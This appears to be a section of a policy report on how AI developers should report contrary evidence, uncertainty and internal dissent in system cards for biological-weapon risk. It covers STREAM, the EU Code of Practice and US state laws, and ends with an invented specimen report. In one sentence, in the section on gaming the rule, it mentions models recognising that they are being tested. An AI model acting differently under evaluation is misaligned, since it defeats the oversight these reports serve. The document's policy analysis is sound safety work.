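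Neither part of the test is enough alone. Marshall's managers could have named the evidence that would stop the launch, data showing that the cold would make the seals fail, but nobody could produce it overnight. An honest scientist may also work for a company that profits from delay. Fisher's fees did not make his genetic explanation false, and Cornfield and colleagues were right to answer it with mathematics instead of pointing to the fees. The report should still answer a doubt that fails the test, but officials should not wait for the doubter to agree.

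The same test applies to the wet-lab trial of novices. A developer can honestly say that the trial left the risk of newer models unsettled and propose a larger trial with those models to settle it. If it sells a model without extra safeguards in the meantime and that decision proves wrong, the public bears most of the harm. Anthropic took on some of the burden of uncertainty itself when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether they were necessary.

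## What a workable reporting rule would require of AI developers

Anthropic chose to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, but another developer could have treated the same doubt as a reason to delay them. A reporting rule can require a developer to state what evidence it had, who objected and when it will reassess. Outsiders can then judge whether the developer was cautious enough, although the rule can't make it cautious.

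### The STREAM standard

A voluntary standard called STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) comes close to a workable reporting rule. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set out 28 criteria for system cards that report chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society.

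Most of the criteria concern details of the tests, such as the number of questions, whether safeguards were on, and how well human experts did. The system card has to include this information even if the developer has published it elsewhere. Version 1 covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, but not trials with people. It also measures only how well a developer reports its tests, so a system card could get full marks and still describe a dangerous model or a badly reasoned decision.

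Five of the criteria are about interpretation, and these bear most directly on conflicting evidence.

| Subject | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | The model's capability and risk level, and how they affect the developer's decisions | How much each test and other source of evidence contributed |
| Evidence that would have changed the conclusions | Which results would have done so | Whether the developer registered them in advance, publicly or with a credible third party |
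| Predictions | How performance may improve over the next three to six months, and what that means for the risk | The reasons, and a tentative date for reaching an important threshold |
| Time for interpretation | Some indication of how long staff had to consider the results before release | A rough figure |
| Uncertainty and disagreement | Whether any notable uncertainties or disagreements arose | A summary of them, and how the developer dealt with them |

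A developer that had no notable disagreements must say so explicitly, and for full credit it must explain how it would have handled one. Requiring an explicit statement is useful because it is easier to hold a company accountable for falsely claiming that nobody disagreed than for staying silent.

### Why the conditions should come first

To illustrate the second criterion, McCaslin and colleagues invented a developer that told British and American government institutes in advance what would raise its model's risk rating. At least three of these five conditions had to hold:

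- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Novices who use the model succeed more often by at least 30 percentage points.
- At least 40% of attempts to get past the safeguards succeed.
- Internal tests show a major increase in the threat in four or more scenarios.
- Most of an expert panel thinks the model needs stricter safeguards.

The number of conditions matters as much as what they are. Suppose a dangerous model has a 60% chance of meeting each condition, a harmless one has a 20% chance, and the conditions are independent.

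| Conditions required | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of flagging a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 9% | 26% |
| Three of five | 32% | 6% |

A company could defend either rule, but if it chooses between them after seeing the results, it can give a model that met exactly two conditions whichever rating it prefers. Registering the rule beforehand prevents this. McCaslin and colleagues still let a developer change its interpretation later if it acknowledges the change.

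### Three dissenters out of eight

The example for the last criterion is also invented. In it, three of the eight core members of a safety team disagree with rating a model "medium risk". One is more worried by what observers saw during a trial with novices than by the trial's figures, and wants a higher rating as a precaution. Another doubts that the tests of the safeguards show what a well-resourced attacker could do, and asks for four to six more weeks of testing. The third expects the model to improve faster than the team's forecast, and wants the team to plan for it crossing the threshold within three months.

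Three outside experts spend three days reviewing both sides. They vote 2–1 for "medium risk" but call the minority's concerns technically sound. The chief executive and the chief safety officer discuss it for two more days and keep the rating, but they schedule the next evaluation earlier, add monitoring and consult biosecurity experts. The company also sends all the positions to the two government institutes, which recommend similar steps.

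This is far more useful than a note that "some staff disagreed", because one dissenter wanted a higher rating, another wanted more testing and the third wanted an earlier threshold date. But the example omits a date for the new evaluation, the reason for turning down the extra weeks of testing, and what the dissenters knew about the disputed points.

Bringing a review forward can be worth a good deal even if the dissenters are probably wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they are right, in which case each month under the lighter safeguards adds $30 million to the expected loss. A review after two months instead of six then saves:

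0.2 × 4 × $30 million = $24 million

The saving depends on the review finding the error. If it has only an even chance of doing so, the saving is $12 million.

### How real system cards scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria it counted, 16 were each at least partly met by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. The best-reported test for o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4's best and 5 of 19 for Gemini's.

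None of the three companies stated concretely what evidence would have reversed its conclusions. Anthropic came closest by publishing a threshold for each benchmark, but it did not explain how the combined results would lead to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, without having to treat it as binding.

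Leaving out a human comparison or a harder version of a test can hide contrary evidence. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest. OpenAI reported results from an easier version of a virology test, with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

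All three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so the scores are a baseline and don't measure how well developers follow the standard. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard they applied, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

Later schemes fill some of the gaps in STREAM. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that combines information on 5,816 models and 101,843 test results, and reports systematic gaps in how developers present them. The tool tracks whether results are reproducible, well documented, traceable and comparable, so it is better at finding missing scores than missing objections. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes setting criteria in advance for uplift studies, which STREAM does not cover.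 The criteria include minimum and maximum education levels for participants, and how often users must succeed before the uplift counts. The paper also criticises earlier assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic for lacking statistical thresholds set in advance.

### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other means. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

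A company that follows the Code must send a model report to the AI Office, a regulator within the Commission, by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company must explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, and describe a safety margin that allows for weak tests and for safeguards that fail. But the company can express the risk in a single word such as "moderate", from which the regulator can learn little about how likely the harm is or how confident the company is in its estimate.

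The Code has stronger requirements for reporting contrary evidence. The report must include every test result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random sampling makes it harder to show only reassuring answers. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for release would fail, and include any available reports from outside evaluators.

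None of the Code's ten commitments expressly requires a company to record dissent. The company has to describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced that decision, and the Code lists freedom to challenge risk decisions as one sign of a healthy culture. A company could satisfy all of this without mentioning, for example, that three of its eight assessors had objected.

The AI Office receives the full report, except for anything that national security law requires the company to remove. The company has to publish a version only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and that version may be a summary with sensitive commercial information removed. Its readers could therefore miss a serious doubt, as readers of the public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq did.

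### What the American states ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. It also bans materially misleading statements about such risks, so a company that hid its strongest contrary evidence might break the law. But it doesn't separately require developers to record uncertainty or internal dissent.

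A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, which gives it a reason to write a framework that is hard to violate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that many frameworks are already vague. They scored 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. The fine is also small next to the cost of many safeguards. A company that skipped the $50 million safeguard in the earlier examples would be fined at most a fiftieth of what it saved.

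New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to publish information about their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither duty covers an objection that an assessor raises before release, when the company could still act on it.

Illinois' SB 315 deals with audits. An auditor could compare a published report with the company's internal records and find a dissent the company had left out, but only if the company had to keep the dissent on file and the auditor was free to report it. The simplest place for a new duty may be the EU model report, because the AI Office already receives it almost unredacted.

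### Who may dissent, and about what

Anyone who ran or reviewed the tests should be able to enter a dissent, including outside evaluators who had access to the evidence. The dissenter should write the text, perhaps in up to 150 words, and managers should be able to reply to it but not edit it. If the company convenes a panel, as in McCaslin and colleagues' example, the dissenters could nominate one of its members, much as NRC employees do.

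STREAM leaves the developer to decide which disagreements are notable. Developers will be tempted to count very few, so the rule should treat a disagreement as notable if the dissenter would have chosen a different verdict, safeguard or review date. For example, if a developer limits access when the chance of serious harm is above 5%, the report needs to mention a disagreement between estimates of 4% and 6%, but not one between 1% and 4%. The developer can send the other disagreements to the regulator in an appendix.

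Staff also need protection for ordinary disagreement. The Code's safeguard against retaliation covers people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the authorities, and who have reasonable grounds to believe it. Like Anthropic's protections for staff who report breaches, it may not cover an analyst who only thinks the risk is higher. The rule should protect anyone who records a dissent, whether or not they turn out to be right. The company could give dissenters' names only to the regulator and publish their number and expertise. A regulator could check once a year whether dissenters had lost their jobs or been moved off safety work, though it would struggle to prove why.

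### When the details are hazardous

Some objections can't appear in full because they would show attackers what to try. STREAM lets a developer leave out such details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, has developers publish main findings and study limitations, share full threat models and detailed interpretation with a trusted network, and keep specific weaknesses in a model private.

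That division could keep dissent out of the public version, because a disagreement about what a test means is a matter of detailed interpretation. The public version should still include the dissenter's conclusion, how serious they think the issue is, and what decision they wanted. A statement such as "One assessor believes the filters are too weak for general release" gives an attacker very little help.

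In its statement, the outside body should confirm that it has read the hidden passage and say whether the passage bears on a disagreement and whether the public summary is fair. Readers still have to trust the body's judgement, which it may have had only days to form.

### Quick decisions and slow evidence

Developers decide on releases in days or weeks, while the wet-lab trial of novices took about eight months from its first session to publication. In McCaslin and colleagues' example of good reporting, the team has two weeks to interpret its results, and the company releases the model ten days later. A company that has to decide this fast should set a date for reassessment and state what evidence it expects by then and what will happen if that evidence is late.

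The EU Code requires companies to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, and also whenever something materially undermines their case for release. But the six-month requirement does not apply if the model has not changed since the last report, or if the company will release a more capable one within a month. The AI Office might therefore never receive an update about a trial that finished after release and left the risk as unclear as before.

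The second exception matters because developers replace models quickly. Anthropic was assessing Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, three months after it published its card for Mythos 5. If a review date applies only to one model, a company can avoid it by releasing the next one. The next model's report should carry over every unresolved dissent and every promised test until the company reports the result or explains why it no longer matters.

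An overdue trial must also disadvantage the developer, because a developer that likes the present arrangement otherwise has no reason to hurry. For example, wider access could expire on the review date unless someone renews it. To meet that deadline, the developer might rush the trial or make it too small, so the report should state the sample size in advance.

### How developers could game the rule

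Stock caveats are the easiest way to comply without informing anyone. "Our tests may not capture all real-world risks" is true of every model, and the experiments on trust suggest that vague hedges do more harm than specific ranges. The rule could require developers to state which claim each caveat weakens, the likely direction of the error, and a test that would help reduce the uncertainty. A reviewer can check whether a caveat is specific by pasting it into another model's system card. If it is still true there, it belongs in a standing appendix. Some general problems, such as models recognising that they are being tested, are too important for an appendix. The report should keep those on the main page with figures for the model in question, though the company may have none.

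A company might also publish one mild dissent and leave out a serious one. To prevent this, it should have to publish the number of dissents it received, with each dissenter's own rating of how much the issue matters, and give the full texts to the regulator. Outside evaluators already have some protection, because the Code lets them keep control over publishing their findings. However, no publication rule can reveal objections that nobody writes down, and a company that hires people who agree with its leaders can accurately report that it received no dissents. Asking each assessor for a private probability estimate before the team meets would help, because a sceptic who is unwilling to file an objection may still give a number.

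Vague conclusions are harder to deal with. STREAM's advance conditions require a developer to name results that would have changed its conclusion, but the developer can choose results that are unlikely to occur. For example, the invented condition required a 30-point gain for novices. Hong and colleagues planned their trial to detect a rise from about 19% to 40%, which is 21 points, so even that doubling would not have met the condition. Given the 6.6% success rate they observed without AI, the AI group would have needed about 37%, more than five times as high. Developers should therefore also estimate, before testing, how likely a dangerous model would be to meet each condition. Outsiders could then object to a condition that a dangerous model would be unlikely to meet. These estimates would be rough, and for the rarest catastrophes they might be little more than guesses.

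Developers assess their own work, and outside evaluators can check some of it. SecureBio, for example, follows published principles for independence, based on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and has released reports on models such as GPT-5.5 separately from their developers. Outsiders can also score system cards, as Reed and colleagues did, which costs little and needs no special access. But a completeness score can't show whether a company left out a result unknown to outsiders. Finding such an omission requires access to internal records and the legal power to demand them, and evaluators invited by companies are usually entitled to neither.

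### A specimen page

The page below is for an invented system, Model K, and covers only the risk that it helps beginners make a biological weapon. The right-hand column shows which of the five positions each line comes from.

| Line | Entry | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release on 1 March 2027 with biology filters on. No customer gets unfiltered access before the review date. The model is below the threshold for limited release that we set in December 2026. | Clear verdict |
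| Likelihood | There is a 10–20% chance that Model K, without filters, at least doubles a beginner's success at a typical laboratory task. Our threshold is 30%. | Graded likelihood and confidence |
| Confidence | Low. We have one small pilot study, and the estimate could move a lot in either direction. | Graded likelihood and confidence |
| Strongest contrary evidence | In the pilot, 7 of 12 beginners with Model K grew healthy cells, compared with 5 of 12 without it. We expect poor technique to stop most beginners at later steps, but we have not tested this. | Safety argument with its doubts |
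| Dissent | Two of nine assessors put the chance at 35–50% and would have limited release to approved laboratories. One of them ran the pilot and saw the model correct beginners' mistakes from photographs. The other seven think those mistakes were unusually easy to spot. | Published dissent |
| What would change the conclusion | A trial with 400 beginners starts on 8 March. We will limit access to approved laboratories if the trial's best estimate is that Model K multiplies success by 1.7 or more, or if outside testers get past the filters in under 40 hours. If the estimate is below 1.2, we will consider unfiltered access for researchers. We lodged these conditions with the AI Office on 11 January, before testing began. | Conditional advice, with a threshold set in advance |
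| Review date | 1 July 2027, brought forward from 1 September because of the dissent. If the trial has not reported by then, we will limit access to approved laboratories until it does. | Conditional advice |

The likelihood line describes the model without filters, so the residual risk depends on how well the filters work. The outside testers' result can therefore change the decision by itself. A fuller report would also give the evidence that the filters work and include a page like this for each of the other serious risks.

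The pilot result fits the majority's estimate but does not rule out the dissenters'. Seven successes against five is a ratio of 1.4, and the rough method used for the wet-lab trial gives about a 20% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The dissenters' higher figure is based on what one of them saw in the laboratory. Readers can decide how much weight to give that observation because the page includes both the observation and the others' reasons for discounting it.

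An official can also use the page without accepting the company's threshold. The majority and the dissenters disagree about whether to limit the release if the threshold is 30%, but both would limit it at 5% and neither would at 60%. An official who favors a 5% threshold can therefore object to the release without deciding which group is right.
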